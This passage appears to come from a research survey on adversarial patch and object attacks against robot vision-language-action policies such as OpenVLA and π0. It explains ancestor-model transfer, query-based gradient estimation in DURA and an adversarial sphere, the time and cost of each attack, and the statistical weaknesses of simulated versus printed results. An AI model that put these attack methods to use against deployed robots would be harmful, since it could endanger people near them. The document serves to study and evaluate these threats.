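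Their other tests suggest that distance from the ancestor isn't the only factor. EDPA attacks the vision encoder, and they apparently ran it with π0.5's own weights, but it spoiled only 1.5% of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a random patch. If corrupting the encoder's current features achieves so little, a perfect copy of those features might not have helped Pang and colleagues much. EDPA did better against π0.5 in the *RefCloth* tests, which used several patches at once. Patches made on π0, which also descends from PaliGemma, spoiled only 8.9% of attempts on π0.5, so a common ancestor did not make the two policies vulnerable to the same pattern.

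If changed features do protect a policy, training methods that limit those changes could weaken that protection. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes knowledge insulation, a technique used in π0.6 that stops the part that generates movements from altering the vision-language model during training. Kachaev and colleagues keep a policy's visual features close to those of a general vision model because this helps with unfamiliar scenes. Both methods could preserve inherited weaknesses along with useful knowledge, but neither paper tests this.

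### Photographs without a moving arm

The experiments on "static real-world images" mentioned in the abstract used BridgeData V2 photographs only to make patches. Pang and colleagues measured every success rate in the LIBERO simulator, and they list the lack of physical robots among the paper's limitations. Patches made with the photographs worked about as well as those made with LIBERO images, so an attacker doesn't need images of the victim's own tasks.

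These results can't show whether a printed patch would work. The software pasted the patch onto each image after shrinking the image to the size the policy receives, so not even resizing blurred the patch. The optimisation included rotation, shear and slight changes in brightness and contrast, but no model of a printer. It also used only the first image of each recording, before the arm had moved far.

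The patch's placement is also artificial. It stayed at one point even in π0.5's wrist view, which an attacker could achieve only by attaching the sheet to the hand or the camera. On a real table, the harm from a grey square and the extra harm from the optimised colours could both be quite different from the simulated figures.

### Knowing which model to attack

The base model of a published policy is easy to find. The papers on OpenVLA and UniVLA name Prismatic-7B as theirs, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) identifies the model inside Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 as Cosmos-Reason2-2B. A company that sells robots has no obligation to disclose its base model, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that concealing it would make the attack much harder.

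Hiding which public model a policy was trained from would not rule out the attack, because an attacker could print one sheet for each likely model. But judging by the PaliGemma result, a sheet made for the wrong model may have no more effect than a grey sheet. Finding the right one would take repeated attempts on the robot.

Wang, Xu and Li consider victims that developers have fine-tuned from a public robot policy instead of a general vision-language model, which lets the attacker use that policy as the surrogate. UPA-RFAS patches made on OpenVLA models left the OpenVLA copies with less than 3% success, compared with about 33% for patches made on Prismatic. The tests differ in detail, but a surrogate more closely related to the victim is clearly more useful to an attacker.

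The ancestor attack therefore matters most when a company has trained a public vision-language model on its own robot data and kept the resulting policy private. The three victim policies here only stand in for such a policy, because their weights are all public. The company can run the same attack on its policy before an attacker does. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping a collection of patches for each ancestor and testing every policy descended from it against them, or training the policies to resist them, but they haven't tried either.

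## Attacks that only query the policy: DURA and adversarial objects

An attacker who can send the victim policy images and instructions and read the resulting movement commands can learn much more about it than one who works only from an ancestor model, even without the victim's weights. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) calls attacks that use only a policy's outputs the most realistic threat to deployed VLAs, although that depends on whether the attacker can query the policy. *SABER* (2026) uses feedback from whole attempts to find harmful edits to the instruction, whereas the attacks below change only what the camera sees.

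### Finding the slope by trial

An attacker without the policy's weights can't compute a gradient but can estimate one. Suppose a patch has only two adjustable numbers, a and b, and the attacker is trying to minimise a loss L, the distance between the policy's command and the one the attacker wants. Let L = (a − 0.8)² + (b − 0.3)². The attacker doesn't know this formula and can only measure L by querying the policy.

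At a = b = 0.5, the loss L is 0.13. Raising a to 0.51 gives 0.1241 and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.1361, so the slope for a is (0.1241 − 0.1361) / 0.02 = −0.6. The same test for b gives +0.4. After these four queries, the attacker therefore raises a to 0.65 and lowers b to 0.40, which cuts the loss to 0.0325.

Another method changes both numbers at once, in randomly chosen directions:

| Change | L after the change | L after the opposite change | Slope | Estimate for (a, b) |
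|---|---|---|---|---|
| a up, b up | 0.1282 | 0.1322 | −0.2 | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| a up, b down | 0.1202 | 0.1402 | −1.0 | (−1.0, +1.0) |
| Average | | | | (−0.6, +0.4) |

Each row takes two queries, however many numbers the patch has. A single row can lead the attacker to change a number in the wrong direction, as the first row does for b, so the attacker needs the average to get the correct slopes.

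A 50 × 50 pixel patch has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 colour values. Testing them one at a time takes two queries each, or 15,000 for a single step. Changing them all at once takes only two queries, but the estimate for each value then includes random contributions from the other 7,499. If all the slopes are of similar size, the error is about 87 times as large as the slope (the square root of 7,499). Averaging n estimates divides the error by √n, so the attacker needs about 7,500 estimates, or 15,000 queries, to make the error as small as the slope. With both methods, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of values.

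Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that this is nearly unavoidable for bowl-shaped losses like the one above. To reach a given accuracy, a search that uses only loss values can need up to d times as many rounds as one that uses gradients, where d is the number of adjustable values. A real patch's loss is not bowl-shaped, so the result is only a guide.

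The number of queries an attack needs also depends on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked an image classifier by altering whole images. The median attack took 11,550 queries when they could see all the probabilities, 49,624 when they saw only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when they saw only the label. A robot policy's exact commands give an attacker fairly detailed information, but an attacker who learns only whether a task failed is closer to the label-only case.

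### Searching through a picture generator

An attacker can reduce the number of values to search by using a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) used one to hide people from object detectors, adjusting 128 numbers instead of the patch's 196,608 colour values. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) cut the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with an older attack that tested pixels separately. Some of that saving came from changing all the values at once, and the rest came from searching fewer values.

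A compact generator can't produce every pattern. *You Only Query Once* (2021) points out that a smaller search space makes the search faster but may exclude the most effective patterns.

### How DURA steers a diffusion model

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, applied this idea to robots in August 2026. Their attack, DURA, searches with a diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder converts it back into pixels. The search runs as follows:

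1. Compress an ordinary picture and partly cover it with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise, which keeps the result looking like a plausible picture.
3. Shift the latent so that the decoded patch brings the policy's commands closer to the attacker's target, such as no movement.
4. Repeat until the noise is gone. Each round also blends in some of the latent that the same picture would have produced without an attack, so that the patch stays recognisable.

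DURA has a white-box version and a version that needs only the policy's action outputs, and they differ only in step 3. The white-box version computes the gradient through the policy and the decoder. The action-output version makes K random variants of the latent, decodes them, pastes each into the same set of camera images and reads the commands. It then estimates the direction as

g = c × average over k of (Lₖ − b) εₖ

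where εₖ is the noise added to variant k, Lₖ is that variant's loss, b is a reference level and c is a constant. Suppose one number in the latent got noise of +1 in one variant, with a loss of 0.30, and −1 in another, with a loss of 0.20. With b = 0.25, the average is (0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05. This is positive, so raising the number makes the loss worse, and DURA lowers it.

With 2,048 variants in each of 100 rounds, one patch takes 204,800 queries. The number of predictions may be higher, because each variant goes into several images. Han and colleagues used batches of 16 when they timed the attack, which would bring the total to about 3.3 million if each image counts separately.

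### DURA's results on OpenVLA and π0-FAST

DURA is a targeted attack, but its attack success rate counts every trial in which the robot fails its task, whatever the arm did, so the table gives failure rates in LIBERO. The ordinary picture is the control patch. "TMA with queries" is a version of the earlier attack that searches directly in pixels with the same number of queries as DURA.

| Patch | OpenVLA, Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | OpenVLA, average | π0-FAST, average |
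|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 27.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| TMA with queries | 43.0% | 36.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, action outputs | 100% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, the pixel search did little more harm than an ordinary picture, while DURA caused 77% of the attempts that would have succeeded with that picture in view to fail. This is strong evidence that the generator makes the queries more useful, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from searching fewer numbers and how much from searching only plausible pictures. DURA was less effective on the Long tasks, where two thirds of attempts already failed with the ordinary picture and DURA made only 39% of the rest fail.

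On π0-FAST, the action-output version surprisingly did as well as the white-box version, and far better than TMA with full access to the weights (58.0%). UPA-RFAS, which relies on transfer from a surrogate, caused 26.0% of attempts to fail, about five points more than the ordinary picture did.

How often the robot did what the attacker wanted is a better measure of control. OpenVLA's movements matched the attacker's target in 25.0% of steps without a patch, 67.3% under the action-output attack and 82.0% under the white-box attack. The same figure for the ordinary picture would show how often any strange object makes the arm hesitate, but Han and colleagues don't give it.

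With 128 variants per round, or 12,800 queries in all, the failure rate was 49%, compared with 100% for the full number of queries. These figures probably describe the Spatial suite, since the average over all four suites was 86%. In that suite, the ordinary picture caused 27% of attempts to fail.

Han and colleagues also made "physical" patches in Wang and colleagues' sense. They made the patches by querying the general OpenVLA model, then tested them on the LIBERO copies in the simulator. The average failure rate was 79.3%, so an attacker who can query only a closely related model may do almost as well as one who can query the target itself.

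### The printed DURA patch

In the physical test, a Franka arm with one fixed camera had to put a slice of bread in a basket. It completed the task without the printed patch. When the researchers put the patch in view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. In other runs, the patch made the arm move forward by mistake.

Switching the effect on and off within one attempt is a good test, because an ordinary failure would be unlikely to start and stop with the patch. But any sheet of paper might have interrupted this policy, and Han and colleagues don't report trying another printed sheet as a control. They also don't report the number of trials, name the policy, or say whether the patch came from the white-box version. The test shows that a printed DURA patch can stop an arm, but that patch may not have been made from queries alone.

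The claim that DURA's patches look natural rests on six automatic measures of image quality, calculated on digital images. By these measures, they were closer to an undisturbed scene than earlier patches were. Lapid and colleagues also asked people how natural their own patches looked. A similar survey of DURA's patches would be more relevant to whether anyone in a workplace would notice the sheet.

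### A patterned ball on the table

Yang and colleagues used a sphere slightly smaller than a tennis ball to attack π0 and RDT, a policy for two-armed robots. In September 2026, they described the attack as part of the first systematic study of physical attacks on mainstream VLAs. Researchers had already published several such attacks, and in March Lee and colleagues had described an adversarial object that draws an arm towards itself instead of the arm's target.

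The search for the sphere's pattern tries to raise a combined score:

score = λ₁ · path + λ₂ · failure + λ₃ · shake − λ₄ · roughness

The path term measures how far the hand strays from its normal route, with more weight on later moments. The failure term counts tasks that succeed without the sphere and fail with it, and has the largest weight. The shake term measures how sharply the hand changes direction between steps, and is 0 for a straight line, 1.41 for a right angle and 2 for a reversal. The last term penalises strong colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. As printed, the path and failure terms have the wrong sign for a search that minimises the total, but the intention is clear from the text.

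The search estimates slopes by changing all the colours at once, as in the two-number example. Each measurement requires a complete simulated attempt, because the score depends on the whole path and the outcome. Yang and colleagues ran 500 rounds for each policy on each task, with two policies and 13 tasks. At two attempts per round, that makes 26,000 attempts, not counting those without the sphere. The optimisation took about a week on one graphics card.

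The pattern has 49,152 colour values, so even 13,000 rounds can give only a rough estimate of which way to change each one. Yang and colleagues say they used queries because the models' gradients are inaccessible, but Tae and Lee computed gradients through π0 for DRIFT.

The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for individual tasks because the paper's own averages don't quite match them. The cluttered scenes also have random lighting and materials.

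| Policy and setting | Without sphere | With sphere | Otherwise successful attempts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated, clear table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 54% |
| RDT, simulated, cluttered | 33.2% | 2.0% | 94% |
| π0, simulated, clear table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 52% |
| π0, simulated, cluttered | 35.7% | 1.8% | 95% |
| RDT, real robot, five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% | 59% |
| π0, real robot, five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% | 53% |

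In the cluttered scenes, the sphere stopped almost every attempt that would have succeeded. Yang and colleagues optimised it on both policies and all 13 tasks, so although they call it universal, the results don't show whether it works on a policy that the attacker has never queried.

They didn't test a plain sphere either, but their comparison of different scores gives a rough idea of its effect. On RDT with a clear table, the full attack lowered success by 32.3 percentage points, while a sphere optimised only for the shake term lowered it by 8.2. Unless the shake-only pattern made the sphere less harmful, a plain sphere would probably lower success by about eight points at most, and the full attack's pattern would account for the rest.

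Yang and colleagues 3D-printed a sphere, applied the optimised pattern and placed it in front of the cameras of a real two-armed Aloha robot. They report that the drop in success on the real robot was 81.4% as large as in the simulator for RDT and 82.2% as large for π0. But the real robot succeeded less often even without the sphere, so its success rate had less room to fall. On the same five tasks, the sphere spoiled a slightly larger share of otherwise successful attempts on the real robot than in the simulator, where it spoiled 54% for RDT and 51% for π0.

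These results would be among the best evidence for sim-to-real transfer, but the paper doesn't give the number of real trials. The share of the effect that carried over to the real robot also varies remarkably little, from 79% to 84% across ten combinations of policy and task. Even with 100 attempts per condition, chance alone would typically move each figure by 13 to 26 points.

### What an attacker could query

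The three main forms of access to a policy require very different amounts of time. The times below are for DURA's 204,800 queries, assuming 0.1 seconds per prediction and one minute per physical attempt.

| Access | What the attacker can change | What comes back | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copy | Every pixel | Commands and gradients | Queries unnecessary |
| Hosted interface | Every pixel | Commands | About 6 hours |
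| Robot that can only be watched | Objects in the room | Visible movements | About 142 days |

Policy weights are easy to download. Physical Intelligence has published π0's weights along with versions adapted to common robots, and Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced open weights for a world action model in November. Anyone with the weights can use the white-box version of DURA, which takes minutes instead of hours. Both studies ran their query attacks on public models without using the gradients. The action-output version of DURA imitates access through a hosted interface. The sphere attack requires running the policy thousands of times in a simulator, which in practice means having a local copy.

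Hosted interfaces to robot policies are new and still restricted. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet. Access is by waitlist. A dishonest customer could query their own model, but presumably not another company's fine-tuned model. DURA's 79.3% result is the closest match to that situation.

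Google's policies are no easier to query. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes an action-generating model that only trusted testers can use, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports a waitlist for the company's most advanced VLA. Any developer can query the model described in Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, but that model plans tasks and calls a separate policy to move the arm, so its answers are of little use for this kind of search.

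Money would not be much of an obstacle. DURA's queries would cost about $490 at $2.40 per 1,000, the price that Ilyas and colleagues cite for a commercial image classifier. The table's six-hour estimate assumes the speed that The Robot Report gives for a policy with 3 to 5 billion parameters. Using 16 images per variant would raise the time to almost four days and the cost to about $7,900. Rate limits could slow the attack further, and a provider might notice hundreds of thousands of images that differ only in one square.

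### Queries on a physical arm

An attacker who can only watch a robot can't paste anything into its images, so every candidate has to be a real object in the room. Neither study attempted this. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* limits what the attacker sees, but its attack still uses the policy's gradients. The sphere's score seems easier to obtain in this setting, because a camera could record the hand's path and the outcome of the task. At a minute each, the sphere's 26,000 attempts would take 18 days without a break, even if making each new sphere took no time.

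Random variation makes the problem worse. If a small change to the pattern raises the failure rate from 50% to 52%, the attacker needs about 5,000 attempts with each version to distinguish that from chance with reasonable confidence. That one comparison would take a week of continuous work. Recording the hand's path would help because it gives more information than success or failure alone.

A simulator avoids much of this noise by starting both attempts from the same state with the same random numbers. The result of Duchi and colleagues also assumes that both measurements in a pair are made under identical conditions. On a real table, the objects never return to exactly the same positions, and the light and π0's random starting numbers change between attempts.

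## Simulated and printed results side by side

Several of the published tests on physical arms used 15 trials or fewer, so chance variation also limits what they can show. Some tests measure how often the user's task fails, while others measure how often the attacker's task is completed. Few compare the patch's effect with that of any other object on the same table.

The table below compares the main attacks. "Failed" means the robot failed the user's task, and "redirected" means it completed the attacker's. Brackets in the simulated column give the rate for a control patch, where available, and a question mark indicates an inference.

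| Attack | Surrogate | Victim policy and real arm | Attacker's access | Patch | Simulated result (control) | Real result | Real trials with patch | Comparison on the arm | Same patch / same policy in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, UR10e | White-box or close to it | Pasted, then printed | 57% or 100% failed (28%) | 43% failed | 100 | None | Probably / unclear |
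| TMA | π0-fast? | π0-fast, Franka | White-box? | Pasted, then printed | 25% failed | 42.5% failed | 200 | A related policy, no patch | Probably / unclear |
| TRAP | GraspVLA | GraspVLA, Franka | White-box | Pasted, then printed | 76% redirected (0.3%) | 33% redirected | 15 | Black square, one run shown | No / unclear |
| TRACO | GR00T | GR00T, SO-101 | White-box | Pasted, then printed | 48% redirected (0%) | 53% redirected | 15 | No patch, older attack's patch | No / no |
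| Opening-frames attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, ROKAE | Nearly white-box | Pasted, then printed | 81% failed | 88% and 92% failed | 100 | No patch | Unclear / unclear |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | Not named | Black-box | Pasted, then printed | 14% to 94% failed, by victim | All failed | 9? | No counted runs | Unclear / unclear |
| OAPA | FastWAM | Not named in the main paper | Black-box in simulation | Rendered, then printed | 51% to 76% failed, by victim (8% to 24%) | No rate in the main paper | Not given there | Not given there | Yes / unclear |
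| DURA | OpenVLA | Not named, Franka | Queries in simulation, unclear on the arm | Pasted, then printed | 86% failed (40%) | Arm stopped while the patch was in view | Not given | Same patch removed and put back | Unclear / unclear |
| Adversarial sphere | π0 and RDT | π0, Aloha | Queries | Rendered, then 3D-printed | 51% of successes spoiled | 53% of successes spoiled | Not given | No sphere | Yes / unclear |
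| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA | UniVLA and CronusVLA, no arm | Black-box | Pasted | 74% and 21% failed (7% and 10%) | – | 0 | – | – |
| Ancestor attack | Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA and UniVLA, no arm | Black-box | Pasted | 67% and 54% failed (51% and 32%) | – | 0 | – | – |

No row clearly uses the same patch and the same policy weights in simulation and on the physical arm. UADA, TMA, OAPA and the sphere come closest, because the researchers apparently reused a pattern from their simulated experiments. In the other rows, subtracting the real rate from the simulated one compares two different attacks.

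Even for UADA, the simulated figure is in doubt, because two versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues give different failure rates, 57.0% and 100%. Both versions give the same rates without a patch and with random noise. The patch lost almost none of its effect on the real arm if the lower figure is right, but more than half if the higher one is. Lu and colleagues also list the higher figures, but with the same standard deviations as Wang and colleagues, so they probably copied them.

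The simulated and physical tests may also define failure differently. In the simulator, Wang and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached the length of the longest training recording in the suite and counted it as failed, so a patch that only slowed the arm could cause a failure. They give no time limit for the UR10e.

### Damage from any patch and damage from the colours

If s₀ is the success rate without a patch, s_c the rate with a control patch and s_p the rate with the optimised one, the total loss splits into two parts:

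s₀ − s_p = (s₀ − s_c) + (s_c − s_p)

Liu and colleagues report that π0 succeeds in 93.00% of attempts with no patch, 76.25% with a random patch and 24.25% with the optimised RMS patch from OAPA. The random patch lowers success by 16.75 points and optimising the colours lowers it by another 52, for a total loss of 68.75 points. With 400 attempts per condition, the 52-point difference has a margin of error of about six points either way.

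Policies that start from different success rates are easier to compare by the share of control-patch successes lost when the patch uses the optimised colours, (s_c − s_p) / s_c. For π0, this share is 52 / 76.25, or 68%. Several simulated attacks rank rather differently by this measure than by their headline rates.

| Attack and victim | Total loss, in points | Lost to the control patch | Added by the colours | Share of control-patch successes spoiled |
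|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack on UniVLA | 68.5 | 1.8 | 66.7 | 72% |
| OAPA on π0 | 68.8 | 16.8 | 52.0 | 68% |
| OAPA on OpenVLA-OFT | 47.0 | 8.8 | 38.3 | 44% |
| OAPA on FastWAM, its surrogate | 60.3 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 43% |
| Ancestor attack on OpenVLA | 35.6 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 32% |
| UPA-RFAS on π0, *RefCloth* test | 26.5 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack on CronusVLA | 12.8 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 13% |

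UPA-RFAS lowered π0's score by twice as many points as VLA-Hijack lowered CronusVLA's, but the patches' colours did about the same harm in both tests. The harm added by the colours can even be negative, as it was for FastWAM on the Spatial suite under OAPA's RMS patch.

A control result from one study can't stand in for a missing control in another, because the harm done by an unoptimised patch depends heavily on its size and position:

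| Policy | Control patch and position | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Noise, 5% of the image, placed clear of objects (Wang and colleagues) | 4.8 |
| OpenVLA | Noise, in the VLA-Hijack tests | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA | Ordinary picture, in the DURA tests | 16.0 |
| OpenVLA | Noise, 5% of the image, placed at random (ancestor attack) | 19.8 |
| OpenVLA | Noise, sometimes covering important objects (EDPA tests) | 21.4 |
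| UniVLA | Noise, in the VLA-Hijack tests | 1.8 |
| UniVLA | Plain grey, placed at random (ancestor attack) | 18.7 |
| UniVLA | Noise, placed at random (ancestor attack) | 25.5 |
| π0 | Noise, in the EDPA tests | 4.7 |
| π0 | Random colours, 25 centimetres wide, under the target | 16.8 |

The two random-placement results for UniVLA differ by almost seven points although only the colours changed, so one control pattern may not be enough. Position matters within a single study too. Wang and colleagues placed noise at a fixed spot chosen for each suite, which lowered OpenVLA's score by 13.5 points on Spatial, but only 3.2 on Object, 2.1 on Long and 0.2 on Goal. Spatial therefore accounts for most of the 4.8-point average drop.

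The UR10e trials had no noise-patch control, but these figures allow a rough estimate of what one might have shown. Noise patches turned about 6% of OpenVLA's successes into failures in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and 29% in the EDPA tests. If the robot would have completed 90% of attempts without a patch, and noise did harm within that range on the real table, 16 to 36 of the 100 trials would have failed with a noise patch in view. The optimised colours would then account for 7 to 27 of the 43 failures.

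This problem affects the ROKAE result much less, because success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%. If a control patch had been as harmful as the one used against π0 in the OAPA tests, which spoiled 18% of its successes, the robot would still have succeeded about 59% of the time. The adversarial patch's colours would then have spoiled about 80% of those remaining successes, though a plain board might do more harm than this estimate assumes.

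### What the trial counts support

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which excludes a true rate if it would produce a result this high or higher, or this low or lower, less than 2.5% of the time. For nine failures in nine attempts, the lower limit is 66%, the rate q at which q⁹ = 0.025.

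| Real test | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UADA on the UR10e | About 43 of 100 | 33% to 53% |
| TMA on π0-fast | 85 of 200 | 36% to 50% |
| UPA-RFAS, if nine attempts | 9 of 9 | 66% to 100% |
| TRACO on the SO-101 | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Older method on the SO-101 | 4 of 15 | 8% to 55% |
| TRAP on GraspVLA | 5 of 15 | 12% to 62% |

With 15 trials, the confidence interval is about 50 percentage points wide, so it can rule out little more than a patch that almost never works or almost always does.

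Ye and colleagues say that the higher success rate of TRACO's printed patch suggests that their closed-loop method strengthens printed attacks. The evidence for this is weak, because TRACO's patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the other patch in 4 of 15. If the two patches were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in roughly a quarter of such experiments (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.26).

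Comparing each patch with no patch gives a clearer result. Without a patch, the robot picked up the toy bee as told in all 15 trials, so it never took the watch. Compared with that baseline, TRACO's eight successes give p ≈ 0.002, while the older method's four give p ≈ 0.10. So TRACO's printed patch, or at least the presence of a sheet on the wall, almost certainly changed what the robot did. The evidence that the older patch had any effect is weaker than its 27% success rate suggests.

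If the true rates were 53% and 27%, researchers would need 50 to 60 trials with each patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ROKAE test had 50 trials per condition and a far larger effect. On the bottle task, success fell from 36 of 50 to 6 of 50, a drop that chance alone would produce less than once in a million experiments.

### Many runs, few scenes

All these intervals assume that the trials are independent. But the 15 attempts used one sheet taped to one wall, in the same light and with the same two objects, so anything peculiar to the room affected all of them. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about other tables than about that set-up.

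In simulation, OpenVLA failed 28.8% of 500 attempts on the Spatial suite with random noise in view. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 24.2 points between the suite's ten tasks. With 50 attempts per task, chance alone would produce a spread of only about six points, so the noise must have affected some tasks greatly and others hardly at all.

Treating the 500 attempts as independent gives a margin of about four points either way. If the question is how the policy would do on new tasks of the same kind, the margin has to come from the ten task averages:

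24.2 / √10 ≈ 7.7

Allowing for the small number of tasks, this becomes a margin of about 17 points. Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of attempts, m is the number in each group and ρ measures how strongly attempts in the same group resemble each other. The spread here implies a ρ of about 0.27, so 500 attempts are worth about 35 independent ones.

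The same formula makes the UPA-RFAS result less impressive. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each. If repeats of a task always end the same way, ρ is 1 and the nine attempts provide only as much information as three independent ones. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 29%.

The simulated tests of TRACO are better in this respect, since each average comes from 50 new layouts with five attempts at each, but the layouts belong to only five pairs of tasks. For a real arm, ten attempts in each of ten arrangements would be more informative than 100 attempts in one, although setting them up would take longer.

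Simulators can repeat the same starting positions under every condition, an advantage that few studies use. Liu and colleagues started every condition from the same ten official positions for each task, so they could compare the control patch and the optimised patch position by position. Some positions may be so hard or so easy that both patches give the same result, and a paired test compares the patches using only the positions where the results differ. On a physical table, researchers can get part of this benefit by alternating the patches within each arrangement instead of testing one in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

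### Choosing which results to report

Selective reporting can also make results misleading. Suppose a group prints ten patches that each work 40% of the time and tests each one 15 times. The best of the ten will succeed in about nine of its 15 trials on average, so a paper that described only that patch would report a success rate of about 60%. None of the papers in the table reports any such selection. But few report how many patches the researchers printed or whether they fixed the number of trials in advance, so readers can't correct for any selection that did occur.

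Some selection is disclosed and reasonable, such as limiting the UR10e test to tasks the policy could perform. TRACO keeps the patch that scored best during its construction runs, which favours patches that scored well by chance. New layouts are therefore a fairer test than those used for construction, and the average was only slightly lower on them (50.6%, compared with 53.5%).

In their simulated tests, Pang and colleagues optimise five patches from different starting points and average them, so their results don't depend on a single run. Lu and colleagues report the patch from the final step of the optimisation instead of the best one, but they don't show how much a second run would differ.

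Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 victims for VLA-Hijack's transfer from real images. This figure combines averages ranging from 17.8% for CronusVLA to 99.8% for OpenVLA, whose four copies are derived from the surrogate. The overall average is therefore almost useless for predicting how well the attack would transfer to a policy from another family.

The published literature may also be selective. A group whose printed patch had no effect can leave out the physical test and still publish the simulated results. Shrestha and colleagues published a physical test with no successes, for aerial images, but we can't know how many similar tests went unpublished. The real-arm rates in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a typical printed patch.

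### Four explanations for a gap

When a printed patch does worse than a simulated one, at least four things could be responsible:

- The printer and camera may have changed the pattern.
- The real scene may differ from the one in the optimisation images.
- The arm may run a policy with different weights.
- The robot's controller may smooth out the bad commands, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

Smoothing makes a fairly specific prediction. A simple controller follows a mixture of its previous output and the new command:

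output now = (1 − a) × previous output + a × new command

If a is 0.3 and the patch adds the same error to every command, the whole error eventually reaches the arm. If the error flips its sign at every step, only a / (2 − a) of it, or 18%, gets through. Smoothing should therefore weaken patches that push the arm steadily in one direction much less than patches that make it jitter. Researchers could check this in the command logs without printing anything. Successful attacks on the UR10e still produced erratic movements, so the controller evidently didn't remove all of them.

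To separate all four explanations, a study would have to change them one at a time. These invented results show how it could work:

| Policy | Scene | How the patch enters the image | Successes spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's copy | Benchmark | Rendered | 95% |
| Simulator's copy | Simulated replica of the real table | Rendered | 85% |
| Arm's own copy | Simulated replica of the real table | Rendered | 60% |
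| Arm's own copy | Real table | Inserted into the live camera images by software | 50% |
| Arm's own copy | Real table | Printed | 40% |

In this example, the change of scene lowers the result by 10 points, the change of policy by 25, and the printer and camera by 10. The drop from 60% to 50% combines the effects of the controller and of any errors in the replica of the real table. Repeating the live-camera test with less smoothing, if the arm can run safely that way, would show how much the controller contributes.

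The live-camera test is the most useful, but the published studies lack it. For a fair comparison with the printed sheet, its software would have to draw the patch in perspective and hide any part of it behind the gripper, as OAPA's does. Each condition would also need its own runs without a patch and with a control patch.

It takes about 390 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. The measured effect of each change can also depend on the order in which the changes are made. If a retrained policy relies on fine detail, printing will weaken the attack more against that policy than against the original, so no single number describes the loss from printing.

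The published results still give some hints. Biton and colleagues found that printing could remove more than three quarters of a patch's effect on an object detector. *TRAP* and Ye and colleagues both corrected for the printer's colours, but neither compared calibrated and uncalibrated prints on the arm. Changing the policy can weaken a patch just as much, even without printing. Many patches lost most of their effect when researchers moved them from one simulated policy to another, so the printer is not necessarily the main obstacle.

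### How far simulation predicts real performance

*Chain of World* notes a strong correlation between SimplerEnv results and real-robot performance. This correlation reflects the order and spacing of the success rates, not how high they are. If three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in a simulator and 60%, 40% and 20% on a real arm, the correlation is perfect, although every simulated rate is 30 points too high. The simulator would be useful for choosing the best policy but unreliable for estimating how often any of them works on a real arm.

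The adversarial sphere results allow a small check of simulation against the real robot. Without the sphere, π0 did better than RDT on both the simulated clear table and the real robot, though the rankings had an even chance of matching by luck. Each policy's real success rate fell between its simulated rates on the clear and cluttered tables. Both findings also held with the sphere in view. But the range between the simulated rates was very wide. For π0 under attack, it ran from 1.8% to 36.8%, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which simulated table one chose. The real averages also cover only five of the 13 tasks.

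Simulation probably predicts a policy's performance less well under attack than without one, because the search for a patch can exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose that a patch's simulated score is the sum of one part that would carry over to reality and one that depends on the simulator's quirks, and that the two parts are independent and vary equally. If the search picks a patch that scores 40 points above average, only 20 of those points, on average, would carry over. Searching more candidates finds a higher score, but half of the gain still comes from the simulator's quirks. Randomly varying the angle and lighting during optimisation reduces this half, but only for the quirks that those variations cover.

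Like an attack, a policy can exploit a simulator's quirks if it was trained and tested in the same simulator, as the LIBERO policies were.

Simulated results could still be useful for ranking attacks. TRACO beat the older method on GR00T both in LIBERO and on the SO-101, though the difference on the physical arm could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues found that their textured objects caused more failures than flat patches on a real arm. But changing the policy can reverse a ranking even in simulation, where UADA narrowly beat UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA and lost to it on OpenVLA-OFT.

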